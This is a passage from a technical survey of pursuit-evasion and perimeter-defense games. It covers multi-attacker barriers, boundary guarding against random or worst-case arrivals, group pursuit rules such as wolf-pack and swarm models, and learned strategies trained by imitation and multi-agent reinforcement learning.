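Attacker A is closer to the defender. If the defender chases A and A runs straight for the border, the defender catches it at (0, 4) after 4 time units and still has enough time to stop B. If A instead runs away from the border, the defender catches it at (0, 6.67) after 6.67 time units. B can then run straight down and reach the border at time 14, while the defender cannot get to that point before time 15.6. The delay allows B to cross anywhere between $x=4.8$ and $x=8.7$.

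The defender can stop both attackers if it pursues B first. However far B draws it away, the defender can still reach every border point about one time unit before A.

Here the defender should pursue the attacker closer to the border first, but that rule can fail too. If A starts at (0, 4.2) and B at (6, 4), B is still slightly closer to the border. But if the defender pursues B first, B can lure it out to (8, 5.33). A then crosses at (0, 0) at time 16.8, when the defender is still 2.4 time units away. The defender can stop both attackers by pursuing A first.

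*One superior pursuer and multiple-evader differential games with two lifelines* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) constructs barriers for several attackers that can choose between two borders, with and without a time delay. The general problem is much harder because the number of possible capture orders grows rapidly with the number of attackers, and each capture point affects all the later chases. Yan and colleagues list repeated capture as an open problem because the usual methods of constructing barriers consider only the capture in progress.

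### Random arrivals on fixed courses

Research on vehicle routing avoids this difficulty by assuming that attackers do not react to the defender. Each one appears and heads for the target at constant speed, so the defender only has to decide which ones to catch and in what order.

Smith, Bopardikar and Bullo (2009), in *A Dynamic Boundary Guarding Problem with Translating Targets*, study a rectangular field of width $W$ and length $L$. Attackers appear at random points on the far edge, at independent random times with an average rate of λ per unit time, and run straight across to the border. The defender has speed 1, uses point capture, and tries to maximise the capture fraction, the long-run share of attackers it catches.

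If the attackers are at least as fast as the defender (α ≥ 1), the defender loses nothing by staying on the border and waiting where each chosen attacker will arrive. After catching one attacker, the defender can catch another if the second is far enough behind the first to leave time to cover the sideways distance between them. Smith and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from each attacker to every other one the defender could catch next. The arrows always lead to later arrivals, so the graph has no cycles, and a program can quickly find the longest path through it. This path gives the largest number of attackers the defender can catch among those already on the field.

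The Longest Path policy follows such a path and recalculates it as new attackers appear. Smith and colleagues compare it with an ideal defender that knows all future arrivals, and prove that it achieves at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha W}{L}$$

times the ideal capture fraction. The reason is that the defender can still get in front of any attacker more than $\alpha W$ from the border, wherever it stands. A poor position can therefore cost it only attackers in the last strip of the field, which makes up a share $\alpha W/L$ of the area. If the field is ten times as long as $\alpha W$, the policy catches at least 90% as many attackers as the ideal defender.

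A simpler greedy policy always takes the reachable attacker closest to the border. Since all attackers have the same speed, this is first-come-first-served with the hopeless cases left out. For $L\ge\alpha W$, its capture fraction is at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi a}\,\operatorname{erf}(\sqrt a)+e^{-a}},\qquad a=\frac{\lambda W}{2},$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. Smith and colleagues use this as a lower bound for the Longest Path policy as well. The bound does not depend on the attackers' speed, only on $\lambda W$, the average number that arrive while the defender crosses the field. It is 54% for two arrivals per crossing and 28% for eight.

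In simulations with 5,000 attackers per run, the Longest Path policy performed within 2% of the ideal defender, even on a field shorter than $\alpha W$, where the guarantee does not apply.

Against slower attackers, the defender does better to leave the border and meet them. In the policy of Smith and colleagues, the defender plans the shortest route through all attackers in the far half of the field. Because the attackers all move at the same velocity, stretching the map by fixed factors turns this into finding the shortest route through stationary points. The defender follows the route for at most $L/(2\alpha)$ time units, before any of these attackers can reach the border, and then plans a new one.

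The far half contains about $\lambda L/(2\alpha)$ attackers. The shortest route through $N$ random points in an area $S$ has a length of about $0.712\sqrt{NS}$ when $N$ is large, so the full route would take about $0.712\,(L/2)\sqrt{\lambda W/\alpha}$ time units. Dividing the time available by this length gives the fraction that the defender catches:

$$\frac{1}{0.712\sqrt{\alpha\lambda W}},$$

or everyone if this is above 1. The estimate becomes exact in the limit of very slow attackers and very frequent arrivals. According to an earlier result that Smith and colleagues cite, no policy can catch a larger fraction than $2/\sqrt{\alpha\lambda W}$. At $\alpha\lambda W=16$, for example, the policy catches about 35% and no policy can exceed 50%. In simulations at α = 0.05, the policy fell up to 5% short of the limiting formula.

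### The worst possible arrivals

A defender's average performance against random arrivals is a poor guide to how it will do against attackers that coordinate when and where they appear. *Competitive Perimeter Defense on a Line* (Bajaj, Torng and Bopardikar, 2021) uses competitive analysis for this case. It compares an online defender, which learns of each attacker only when it appears, with an optimal offline defender, which knows every arrival in advance. The competitive ratio is the maximum, over all arrival sequences, of the offline defender's captures divided by the online defender's. An algorithm is $c$-competitive if its competitive ratio is at most $c$, so a 2-competitive defender always catches at least half as many attackers as the offline defender would.

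In their game, attackers appear at either end of the line from −1 to 1 and run inwards to a target between −ρ and ρ. The defender can run anywhere on the line. The simplest policy, Sweep, runs back and forth between the two ends and ignores the attackers. Its worst case is an attacker that appears at one end just after the defender has left it. The defender needs $3+\rho$ time units to run to the other end and back to the edge of the target nearest the attacker, while the attacker needs $(1-\rho)/\alpha$ to reach that edge. Sweep therefore catches every attacker if $\alpha\le(1-\rho)/(3+\rho)$. Above this limit it has no finite ratio, because all the attackers could appear at an end just after the defender leaves it.

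Under the Compare and Capture policy, the defender counts the attackers on its own side and those in a certain band on the other side, then goes after the larger group. Within the policy's range of speeds, every attacker is included in one of these comparisons before it can reach the target, so the defender catches at least half of all attackers.

Under the Capture with Patience policy, the defender waits at one edge of the target and sorts attackers into groups that arrive within $2\rho$ time units, the time it needs to cross the target. The defender crosses only if the group it would catch on the other side is larger than the next three groups on its own side combined. Bajaj and colleagues prove that the defender loses at most three attackers for each one it captures, so the policy is 4-competitive.

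The table gives the speed ratios at which each result holds, with examples for a narrow and a wide target:

| Result | Condition | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep catches everyone | $\alpha\le\frac{1-\rho}{3+\rho}$ | α ≤ 0.250 | α ≤ 0.143 |
| Compare and Capture is 2-competitive | $\frac{\alpha\rho}{1-\rho}+\frac{\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\le\frac14$ | α ≤ 0.525 | α ≤ 0.218 |
| Capture with Patience is 4-competitive | $\alpha\le\frac{1-\rho}{6\rho}$ | α ≤ 0.667 | α ≤ 0.167 |
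| First-come-first-served has no finite ratio | $\frac{2}{1+\alpha}+\rho>\frac{1-\rho}{\alpha}$ | α > 0.531 | α > 0.236 |
| No algorithm has a ratio below 2 | $\alpha\ge\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$ | α ≥ 0.667 | α ≥ 0.333 |
| No algorithm has a finite ratio | $\alpha>\frac{1-\rho}{2\rho}$ | never | α > 0.500 |

The defender is always faster in this game, so the last condition never applies on the narrow target. On the wide target, there is no reason to use Capture with Patience, because Compare and Capture has a better ratio and a wider range. Between α = 0.218 and 0.5, none of the three policies has a guarantee on the wide target, but the results do not rule out another policy that has one.

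First-come-first-served fails because an attacker can act as a decoy just by arriving first. Suppose one attacker appears on the right and, a moment later, a hundred appear on the left. The defender runs right to catch the single attacker and cannot get back in time for the others. A defender that went left at once would have caught all hundred.

The proof that no algorithm has a finite ratio on a wide target uses a similar trap. Single attackers appear on the right, two time units apart, until the defender first reaches the right edge of the target. At that moment, a large group appears on the left. The defender needs $2\rho$ time units to cross the target, but the group arrives sooner, so the defender captures at most one attacker. If the defender never reaches that edge, the single attackers keep coming and it catches none. An offline defender catches the whole group and all but the last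 of the single attackers. The arrivals can be fixed in advance because the defender's algorithm is deterministic, so whoever plans them can work out when it will reach the right edge.

Worst cases of this kind may be rare. Bajaj and colleagues simulated random arrivals at a rate of 5 per time unit with ρ = 0.2, and their policies caught at least half of the attackers even at speeds outside the ranges where the policies' guarantees hold.

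On a surface, the defender has to patrol an arc instead of running between two points. *Competitive Perimeter Defense of Conical Environments* (Bajaj, Torng and colleagues, 2021) considers a sector of a disc with radius 1, where attackers appear on the outer edge and run towards the centre. For a half-disc with a target of radius 0.5 and a defender with a capture radius of 0.1, a sweeping policy catches every attacker only up to α = 0.053. A version of Compare and Capture that chooses which half of the arc to sweep is 2-competitive up to α = 0.106. No algorithm has a finite ratio above α = 0.625, which leaves a wide gap between what these two policies guarantee and what is known to be impossible. A third policy, Stay Near Perimeter, divides the sector into smaller ones and waits at the target's edge in one with many attackers. Its ratio depends on the size of the whole sector and the capture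 radius.

*Competitive Perimeter Defense in Tree Environments* (2024) extends these ideas to trees. Its Compare and Subtree Sweep policy has a ratio of $\delta^s$, where $\delta$ is the number of branches at each vertex and $s$ is a depth the defender chooses. In a tree of depth 5 with two branches at every vertex, the policy covers more cases than a full sweep only if $s$ is at least 2, which gives a ratio of at least 4.

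All these guarantees hold for every sequence of arrivals, but the proofs assume that attackers keep to their courses once they appear. Within its range of speeds, Sweep would also catch attackers that could stop or turn back on the line, because they can't get around the defender. Capture with Patience is more vulnerable because its defender never leaves the target. A large group could draw the defender to one edge and then stop short, while other attackers enter at the other edge.

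### Attackers that help the next one

*Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (Pourghorban, Dorothy and colleagues, 2022) combines a stream of arrivals with attackers that react to the defender. One attacker at a time appears at a random point on a circle around a round target. The next appears when the defender catches the current one or it reaches the target. The defender is faster and always sees the attacker, but the attacker notices the defender only within a certain distance. Until then, the attacker runs straight towards the centre. Pourghorban and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that this is its best course.

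The attacker always notices the defender at the same distance, so its Apollonius circle at that moment is always the same size. The defender tries to position itself so that this circle just touches the target. The attacker then cannot get in, but it can still run to the point of the circle farthest from the target, drawing the defender there. All captures therefore happen at the same distance from the target's centre, on what Pourghorban and colleagues call the capture circle.

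A defender at the centre can catch the next attacker wherever it appears. From the capture circle, it can do so only if the attacker appears within a certain angle of its position, which happens with a probability $p$. If the defender cannot get into position in time, it lets the attacker through and returns to the centre. Between two such failures it makes $1/(1-p)$ captures on average, so its long-run capture fraction is

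$$\frac{1/(1-p)}{1/(1-p)+1}=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The defender therefore catches at least half of the attackers, even if $p$ is zero.

In one of the paper's simulations, the target has a radius of 5, attackers appear 10 units outside it, α is 0.8, and attackers notice the defender from 1 unit away. Each captured attacker can draw the defender 4.4 units beyond the target's edge. The formulas give $p$ of about 0.64 and a capture fraction of about 73%. The average over 100 simulated sequences of 200 attackers closely followed the theoretical curve.

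Luring causes all the losses in this example. If the attackers could not sense the defender, the defender could wait for each one at the target's edge. It would need at most 10 time units to cross to the opposite side, and the attackers need 12.5 to arrive, so it would catch every one.

In another set of calculations, with α = 0.75, increasing the attackers' sensing distance by one unit cancelled the benefit of detecting them about 2.5 units earlier.

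When attackers arrive at regular intervals, several can be on the field at once, and the defender also has to choose which one to chase. *Target Defense against Periodically Arriving Intruders* (2023) compares three policies for this choice at different arrival intervals. Nearest Agent chases the attacker closest to the defender, Earliest Breach chases the one that will reach the target soonest, and Weighted Distance combines the two criteria. The paper also derives a lower bound on the fraction of attackers captured. All attackers in this version move straight towards the centre.

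*Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders: Algorithm for Agents with Dubins Dynamics* (2025) also considers attackers that arrive one at a time, but limits how sharply the players can turn. In a simulation with three attackers and a target of radius 10, the defender caught the first two about 15.4 units from the centre. The third appeared 134 degrees around from where the second was caught, and entered the target while the defender was heading back to the centre.

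## Simple pursuit rules in groups

Researchers who simulate robot swarms or animal packs often give every pursuer a fixed rule instead of deriving strategies from game theory, then observe what the group does. The table describes six common rules.

| Rule | What a pursuer does at each moment | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Group pure pursuit | Heads for the evader | The evader's position |
| Constant bearing | Matches the evader's sideways velocity and uses the rest of its speed to close in | The evader's position and velocity |
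| Proportional navigation | Turns $N$ times as fast as its line of sight to the evader turns, with $N$ usually from 3 to 5 | How fast the line of sight is turning |
| Nearest target | Finds the closest evader and moves towards it | The positions of the evaders |
| Relay pursuit | Chases if it is the best placed pursuer, and otherwise waits | All positions, or a message that it is its turn |
| Attraction and repulsion | Adds a pull towards the evader to a push away from teammates, and follows the sum | The positions of the evader and the teammates |

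Constant bearing is also called parallel pursuit. Proportional navigation, a standard rule for guided missiles, lies between pure pursuit and constant bearing. It is the same as pure pursuit when $N=1$ and the pursuer initially heads straight at the evader, and it approaches constant bearing as $N$ grows.

In relay pursuit, only one pursuer chases the evader at a time, which saves effort but means the pursuers can't close in from different sides. Sun and Tsiotras study it with two pursuers and a decoy that tries to avoid capture for as long as possible to give other evaders more time. In *Relay Pursuit of an Evader by a Heterogeneous Group of Pursuers* (2020), the evader runs from the nearest pursuer, whether or not that pursuer is chasing it.

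### How pure pursuit breaks up a ring

Makkapati and Tsiotras (2019), in *Optimal Evading Strategies and Task Allocation in Multi-player Pursuit–Evasion Problems*, compare groups that use pure pursuit with groups that use constant bearing. Let $r$ be the distance from a pursuer to the evader, φ the direction of the line between them, and $\theta_E$ the evader's heading. With the pursuers' speed set to 1, pure pursuit gives

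$$\dot\varphi=\frac{\alpha}{r}\sin(\theta_E-\varphi).$$

Under pure pursuit, every line of sight turns towards the evader's heading, so pursuers that start on different sides end up bunched behind the evader. Under constant bearing, each line of sight keeps its direction, so pursuers that start in a ring around the evader stay in a ring around it.

At equal speeds this can decide who wins. Suppose three pursuers are evenly spaced around the evader, 10 units away, and it runs straight through the middle of a gap. With constant bearing, the two pursuers beside the gap meet it after 10 time units. With pure pursuit, the quantity $s+\alpha p$ from the one-against-one chase stays constant at α = 1, and a pursuer that has dropped in behind the evader stays at a distance of

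$$\frac{d\,(1+\cos\theta_0)}{2}.$$

The final separation is 2.5 units for the two pursuers beside the gap, so they follow the evader forever unless their capture radius is larger. *An Analytic Study of Pursuit Strategies* (Vlassakis, 2020) considers this separation for pursuers with a capture range.

More pursuers can make up for the poor steering. The final separation falls to 0.67 units with six evenly spaced pursuers and 0.17 with twelve. With a capture radius of 0.5, pure pursuit needs seven pursuers to stop this straight run, but an evader that plans its course against the rule may still get past seven.

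Pure pursuit can, however, be faster than constant bearing. If one pursuer starts 10 units from an evader with α = 0.5, and the evader runs straight at right angles to the initial line between them, constant bearing takes 11.5 time units and pure pursuit 13.3. If the evader instead keeps dodging left and right in tiny steps, pure pursuit takes 10, while constant bearing still takes 11.5 because the pursuer copies every sideways movement.

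Dodging also helps an evader inside a ring of pursuers. With three evenly spaced constant-bearing pursuers 10 units away and α = 0.5, an evader that runs straight is caught within 8.7 time units. An evader that switches rapidly between three headings, one towards each pursuer, lasts 10.7. Makkapati and Tsiotras argue that a best evasion path exists because each pursuer's closing speed can take any value in an interval. But the theorem they use applies only if the possible combinations of closing speeds form a convex set, and this set is not convex when there is more than one pursuer.

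### Leaving out pursuers that cannot help

Makkapati and Tsiotras also give a rule for choosing who should chase, based on the evader's Apollonius circle with each pursuer. A pursuer is active if the evader could follow some straight course that reaches that pursuer's circle before any other. The remaining pursuers are redundant and stand still. Checking whether one pursuer in a group of $n$ is active takes on the order of $n^2$ steps.

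The test relies on the conjecture that a pursuer who cannot capture the evader on any straight course cannot do so on a winding one either. In the simulations, five pursuers faced an evader with α = 0.6 and a capture radius of 0.1. At preset times, the evader picked one of three headings at random. Four pursuers were active at first and one of them made the capture, while the fifth never moved. The outcome was similar under pure pursuit, which requires a more complicated curve in place of the circle. Because the evader did not react to the pursuers, the simulations show how the allocation works, but not how well it performs against an evader that tries to escape.

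Makkapati and Tsiotras (2020), in *Apollonius Allocation Algorithm for Heterogeneous Pursuers to Capture Multiple Evaders*, extend the method to pursuers with different speeds. If a pursuer is active for several evaders, the algorithm assigns it to the one it could reach soonest in a head-on approach. It then checks whether idle pursuers can help capture the evaders that lost a pursuer, and repeats the process until each pursuer has at most one evader. They demonstrate the algorithm with ten pursuers against five blindly moving evaders, each slower than every pursuer.

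This method provably catches all the evaders in finite time, whatever they do, because the pair with the shortest head-on time always keeps its assignment and that time falls at a guaranteed rate until there is a capture. The same argument covers a simpler rule, in which faster pursuers with equal speeds each run straight at the nearest evader. The distance between the closest pursuer and evader then shrinks at a rate of at least $1-\alpha$. If α = 0.6 and that distance is initially 8 units, the first capture happens within 20 time units. On open ground, the nearest-target rule therefore catches every evader, although a single faster pursuer could eventually do that too.

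### Chasing the nearest target on a grid

When the evaders are as fast as the pursuers, this proof no longer works, and capture depends on surrounding the evader. Kamimura and Ohira (2009), in *Group Chase and Escape*, simulate this case on a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges are connected. At each step, every pursuer moves one cell towards its nearest evader, and every evader moves one cell away from its nearest pursuer. The players start in random cells, and the results are averages over 10,000 runs.

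Although no pursuer takes account of its teammates, groups often close in from several sides as if they were cooperating. With ten evaders and roughly a hundred pursuers, the time $T$ until the last capture is proportional to $N^{-3}$, where $N$ is the number of pursuers. In larger groups, it is proportional to $N^{-0.75}$. Kamimura and Ohira define the cost per evader as $NT/10$, the pursuers' total working time divided by the number of evaders. Doubling the number of pursuers cuts this cost to a quarter in the first range but raises it by about 19% in the second, so the group size that minimizes it lies between the two. With 9,990 pursuers, the grid is full and the chase ends in one step, at a cost of 999.

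This optimum exists because the evaders flee. If they wander at random, a single pursuer can catch them, and each extra pursuer raises the cost.

The pursuers' accidental cooperation tends to fade as the game goes on. In the same model with 200 pursuers and ten evaders, *Quantification of group chasing and escaping process* (2012) finds that pursuers surround almost every evader at first. The pursuers that capture an evader end up close together, so they then have the same nearest evader and follow it from one side. Greedy cops on a cycle also get stuck following from one side.

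It is unclear whether some random movement cures bunching. Kamimura and Ohira find that when there are about as many pursuers as evaders, a moderate amount of randomness shortens the chase. At the best level, a player usually moves in a sensible direction about 88% of the time. But they add the randomness to both teams, so the gain may come from the evaders' mistakes. *The effect of laziness in chasers in group chase and escape model* (2016) lets only the pursuers move at random, and finds that making them all equally "lazy" lengthens the chase. A few lazy pursuers may help, because according to *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning*, pursuers that more or less stay where they are can help the others form a pincer.

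Kamimura and Ohira also tested a group of 100 pursuers in which some chased and the others wandered at random. Just five to ten chasers cut the cost drastically. With so few chasers, including the wanderers lowered the cost, but with 30 or 40, the cost was lower without the wanderers.

### Keeping the pursuers apart

A more direct solution is to make the pursuers repel each other. *Group chasing tactics* (Janosov, Virágh and colleagues, 2017) adds this repulsion to a model with a faster evader, limited acceleration and a delay before players see each other's movements. It also replaces the connected edges with a wall, because an evader that crosses a connected edge can reappear among the pursuers on the opposite side.

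The arena is a disc with a radius of 150 metres. The pursuers run at up to 6 metres per second and the evader at 8, so α is 1.33. Capture means coming within a metre, and a run ends after 600 seconds. Each pursuer follows three steps:

1. Predict where it could meet the evader if the evader keeps its course, looking ahead no further than a set time.
2. Add a pull towards that point to a push away from teammates within a set range.
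3. Accelerate towards the resulting velocity, within its limits.

The evader runs from all pursuers within its sensing range and gives the nearest ones the most weight. It can zigzag, slide along the wall, and dash between two pursuers if it would get through before they close the gap.

One or two pursuers never caught this evader, but three caught it in every run once Janosov and colleagues had tuned the rule. The rule worked best when repulsion was about 0.9 times as strong as attraction. With weak repulsion, the pursuers formed a tail behind the evader. When repulsion equalled attraction, they settled into a fixed grid and stopped closing in.

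Janosov and colleagues found that a group's success divided by its size was highest with three pursuers in the plane and five in three dimensions. A larger group may still catch the evader just as reliably. Among small groups, odd numbers did better than even ones, because symmetrical formations of an even number of pursuers tended to leave a gap.

Prediction helped badly tuned groups most, bringing them close to the performance of the best group. A prediction limit of about 0.4 seconds was enough for the best group, and a longer limit slowed the chase because the pursuers aimed too far ahead.

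Janosov and colleagues simulated one fixed escape rule, and an evader that planned against the formation might do better. They nevertheless call their results "solid proof" that a lone pursuer cannot catch a faster evader in these conditions and that groups need strong interaction. The wall also matters, because at α = 1.33 each pursuer can block an angle of about 97 degrees, so three pursuers on open ground could not cover every straight escape route.

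The review *Non-Markovian and Collective Search Strategies* (2023) notes that other models give repulsion the same role. It also describes a model in which evaders last longest when the range at which pursuers and evaders react to each other is intermediate.

### Wolf packs

In *Wolf-Pack (Canis lupus) Hunting Strategies Emerge From Simple Rules in Computational Simulations*, Muro, Escobedo and colleagues (2011) reproduce pack hunting with two rules. Each wolf moves towards the prey until it reaches a minimum safe distance. It then moves away from other wolves that are about the same distance from the prey. The wolves need to know only the positions of the prey and each other, and they hunt with no leader or signals.

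The rules are enough for the simulated wolves to track, chase and encircle the prey. Gizmodo reports that the simulation used five wolves, and Discover's *Wolves May Not Need to be Smart to Hunt in Packs* describes an apparent ambush, in which one wolf circles ahead of prey that is trying to break away. Real wolves could therefore hunt this way without planning, though the simulation doesn't show that they do. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* reports that simulated predators trained by reinforcement learning can also coordinate through simple decisions based on distance.

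The same rules do not always keep a large pack in a single ring around the prey. *Group Size Effect on the Success of Wolves Hunting* (Escobedo, Dutykh and colleagues, 2015) finds that packs of up to five wolves always settle into a regular polygon around the prey. In larger packs, the polygon is stable only if the safe distance is long enough. In one case, seven wolves form a heptagon with a radius of 1.97 in the model's units, but if an eighth joins, the pack splits into two rings with radii of 1.88 and 2.24. Escobedo and colleagues assume that such a split disrupts the hunt because some wolves then have better positions than others.

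On this assumption, the best pack size is five for elk and eleven for bison, which are more dangerous and keep the wolves farther away. In field observations in Yellowstone, hunting success stopped rising at about four wolves for elk and eleven for bison. The agreement is weak evidence for the model, since Escobedo and colleagues had no measured distances and the bison result depends on the values they chose. The biologists who made the observations offer another explanation for elk, that wolves in large packs hold back to avoid injury.

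### Swarms that guard a point

Rules that work well against one attacker may do badly when attackers plan around them. In *Competing Swarms of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shishika, Sherman and Paley (2017) simulate ten defenders around a small protected area. Attackers fly straight towards the area at constant speed and never react to the defenders, but they choose their arrival times and directions. To capture an attacker, a defender must stay with it, which requires a similar velocity. In these simulations, the two velocities may differ by at most 47% of the attacker's speed, so a defender standing still when the attacker arrives is too slow to respond.

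The defenders use one of two rules. In random swarming, they stay near the protected area and maintain their spacing while random pushes keep them moving, so one of them may already be flying in the right direction to intercept an attacker. In velocity alignment, a defender that detects an attacker sends a one-bit alarm. Defenders in range copy the sender's velocity and pass the alarm on, which gives distant defenders a head start.

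When 20 attackers arrived one at a time from random directions, defenders using velocity alignment captured more of them overall, but defenders using random swarming captured more before the attackers reached the protected area. Under both rules, defenders captured a smaller share when the attackers arrived in quicker succession.

To compare the attackers' plans, Shishika, Sherman and Paley give an attacker $e^{-t/\tau}$ points for reaching the area at time $t$ and subtract η points if a defender captures it, before or after it arrives. Let $P_c$ be the chance of capture at any time and $P_b$ the chance of capture before arrival. Another attack is worthwhile only while

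$$(1-P_b)\,e^{-t/\tau}>\eta P_c.$$

With $P_c=0.8$, $P_b=0.32$ and η = 0.5, for example, the attackers should stop after about $0.53\tau$.

In a further test with ten attackers and η = 1, attackers that waited to form groups of five scored more than attackers that came as soon as they were ready, and groups that approached from all sides scored more still. Velocity alignment was the better defence against attackers that did not wait and against groups that did not spread out, but random swarming was better against groups that did. An alarm that sends many defenders the same way helps against attackers on similar courses but leaves the defenders badly placed for one that comes from elsewhere. Which rule is better therefore depends on the attackers' plan, even though no attacker responds to a defender's movements.

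### Simple rules against equilibrium strategies

In the pincer from the game of two cutters, two pursuers, both faster than the evader, each start 10 units from it on opposite sides. The evader's best course is to run at right angles to the line between the pursuers. The table gives the capture time for this run under the best pursuit and under pure pursuit.

| Speed ratio | Best pursuit | Pure pursuit |
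|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| α = 0.5 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| α = 0.9 | 22.9 | 52.6 |

A large speed advantage makes the simple rule almost as good as the best one, because the evader moves only a short way while the pursuers approach. When the speeds are close, small steering errors delay capture a lot. An evader that knows the pursuers' rule might last even longer than the last column shows. Von Moll, Fuchs and Pachter (2020), in *Optimal Evasion Against Dual Pure Pursuit*, find the best evasion strategy against two faster pursuers with a capture radius, and show that either one pursuer captures the evader alone or both reach it together. Makkapati, Sun and Tsiotras, in *Optimal Evading Strategies for Two-Pursuer/One-Evader Problems*, derive the evader's best replies to both pure pursuit and constant bearing.

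How much a player loses by using a simple rule also depends on the payoff. *Pursuit-evasion differential games of players with different speeds* (2022) tests one-against-one games in which the two players move in spaces of different dimensions. Against the best evader, pure pursuit raised the payoff from 10.43 to 11.05, about 6% worse for the pursuer. In a game with a target, where the defender wants a high payoff, the defender got 3.23 with pure pursuit and 0.005 by running straight to the target, both against the best attacker. With its equilibrium strategy, the defender got 4.23 against an attacker that ran straight for the target. By the saddle-point inequality, the value of the game lies between 3.23 and 4.23.

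Few such comparisons exist for larger groups. Casini and Garulli (2022) note that researchers have hardly studied how much pursuers gain by using the full state of the game instead of local information. Casini and Garulli (2025) look for conditions under which three or more pursuers can reuse the optimal strategy for two.

Near the barrier, a small loss of time can turn a successful defence into a failure. In the earlier border example, the defenders start at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the attacker starts at (0, 3), and α = 0.75. Under best play, the defenders catch the attacker 0.69 units above the border. If both defenders use pure pursuit and the attacker runs straight down, the attacker crosses the border after 4.00 time units, but the defenders would need 4.56 to catch it.

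The same calculation works for any attacker that starts midway between the two defenders. The attacker beats pure pursuit from any height below 3.40, but beats the best joint defence only from heights below 2.25. Two defenders using pure pursuit therefore do no better here than a lone defender using the best strategy, who also fails only below 3.40.

An average success rate, like those in Allen's drone simulations, can hide failures of this kind.

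## Learned strategies compared with scripted and game-theoretic ones

A learned strategy, or policy, is usually a neural network that takes a player's observations as input and outputs an action. In imitation learning, training adjusts the network's parameters until its actions match those in many examples of a strong strategy. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the parameters over repeated games to increase the player's reward. When several players learn in the same game, this is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

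### Copying a central planner

A central planner that sees everything can assign defenders to attackers by maximum matching, but a defender in the field may see only what is near it. *Learning Decentralized Strategies for a Perimeter Defense Game with Graph Neural Networks* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to make the planner's choices from local information. The defenders move over a dome while equally fast attackers run towards it along the ground. Each defender processes the relative positions of up to ten attackers and three teammates, then shares the result with its neighbours through a graph neural network, which combines this information into a probability for each attacker it might chase. The defender plays the known one-on-one strategy against the attacker with the highest probability, so the network only has to learn the assignment.

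Lee and colleagues trained the network on examples from games with ten players a side. Its number of parameters does not depend on team size, so they could test the same network with up to 100 a side, playing ten games at each size. With ten a side, it caught 63% of the attackers, which was 95% of the planner's total. With 100 a side, it caught 54%, about 1.5 times as many as defenders that each chose greedily. In large teams, the full network caught 3.4 times as many attackers as a version without message passing.

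Lee and colleagues did not run the planner with more than ten agents a side because they thought maximum matching would take too much computation. But the Hungarian algorithm can easily match 100 defenders with 100 attackers, so they could have tested how well the network copies the planner at that size. Because the planner assigns one defender to each attacker, it also misses captures that two defenders can make only together, and a perfect copy would miss them too.

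### A training loop with self-play

In self-play, both sides learn, and each provides the other's opponents. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train three simulated drones with nets and one equally agile evader. The pursuers have 10 seconds to make a catch. Training repeats these steps:

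1. Each drone observes its own velocity and orientation, the relative positions and velocities of the others, its altitude and its distance from the walls.
2. The network outputs a total thrust and rates of rotation. All three pursuers use the same network, each with its own observations.
3. The drones receive their rewards. A catch gives each pursuer 10 points and costs the evader 10. The evader gains 0.04 points for each time step it survives, and the pursuers lose the same amount. A drone that crashes loses 30.
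4. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. A second network, which sees the whole game, estimates the expected reward during training only.
5. The program chooses the next opponents. Half of the games are against the other side's latest policy and half are against earlier versions from a pool. When the learning side does well enough against the whole pool, the program adds a frozen copy of its policy to that side's own pool, and the other side starts to learn.

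The pool is meant to stop a policy from forgetting how to beat old opponents. If a policy scores $x$ against an opponent, from 0 to 1, the program draws that opponent with a probability proportional to $(1-x)^2$. If the policy scores 0.2 against one opponent and 0.8 against another, the program therefore draws the first 16 times as often as the second. Each side trained for five billion time steps, and the whole process took about five and a half hours on one computer.

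The trained pursuers rarely surrounded the evader. More often, one attacked at high speed while the other two approached slowly, ready for a second attempt. They also pushed the evader towards the edge of a small zone in the middle of the arena. Only the evader loses points near that edge, and this rule accounts for part of the pursuers' success.

### Using the exact solution as a reward

Learning is slow when a policy has to discover both how to find an attacker and how to catch it. *Game-Theory-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Border Defense* (Das, Dorothy and colleagues, 2026) uses the solution of the border game so that the defenders have to learn only the search. One or three defenders search a unit square for an attacker that starts near the top and runs straight down. As soon as a defender comes within sensing range, all players can see each other. The program then calculates the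 lowest point of the overlap of the attacker's Apollonius circles, gives the defenders the height of that point as their reward, and ends the game.

Das and colleagues compare this method with ordinary training in which the defenders learn the whole task. In 1,000 test games with three defenders and α = 0.3, the defenders trained with the exact solution detected 67.1% of attackers, against 45.2% for those trained the ordinary way. The median value of the game at the moment of detection was also higher, at 0.768 against 0.701.

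Most of the second difference must come from detecting attackers earlier, although Das and colleagues read it as a sign of better positioning. With these speeds and a sensing range of 0.15, an attacker under best play gets between 0.035 and 0.064 units below the point of detection, wherever the defenders stand. Positioning can therefore explain at most 0.03 of the 0.067 difference.

The average rewards in training, 0.745 and 0.626, are harder to interpret. The first is calculated assuming perfect pursuit after detection, while the second is based on the pursuit the defenders learned. The first is also too high to be consistent with the test results, in which the defenders detected 67.1% of attackers. Each capture scores at most 1, so their average reward could not exceed 0.671.

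The attacker in this game does not react to the defenders before detection. An attacker that knew the learned search pattern might find a way between the defenders.

### Approximating the HJI solution

Neural networks can also replace the grid when the HJI equation has too many dimensions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* works backwards from the end of the game in short windows of time. In many games, a player's best action is to set each control to one of its limits, such as turning as sharply as possible to the left or right. For each control, the program tries both limits and compares the estimated values of the states they lead to. One network learns to imitate the better choices, and another learns the value of the game from the results. After finishing a window, the program freezes its networks and uses their values as the end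 condition for the window before it.

The ten-dimensional test is the game with two pursuers, an evader and a round obstacle. The comparison strategies simulate many random courses a short way ahead and steer towards the better ones. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader.

| Pursuers | Planning-based evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Planning-based | 36% | 0% |
| Learned | 88% | 42% |

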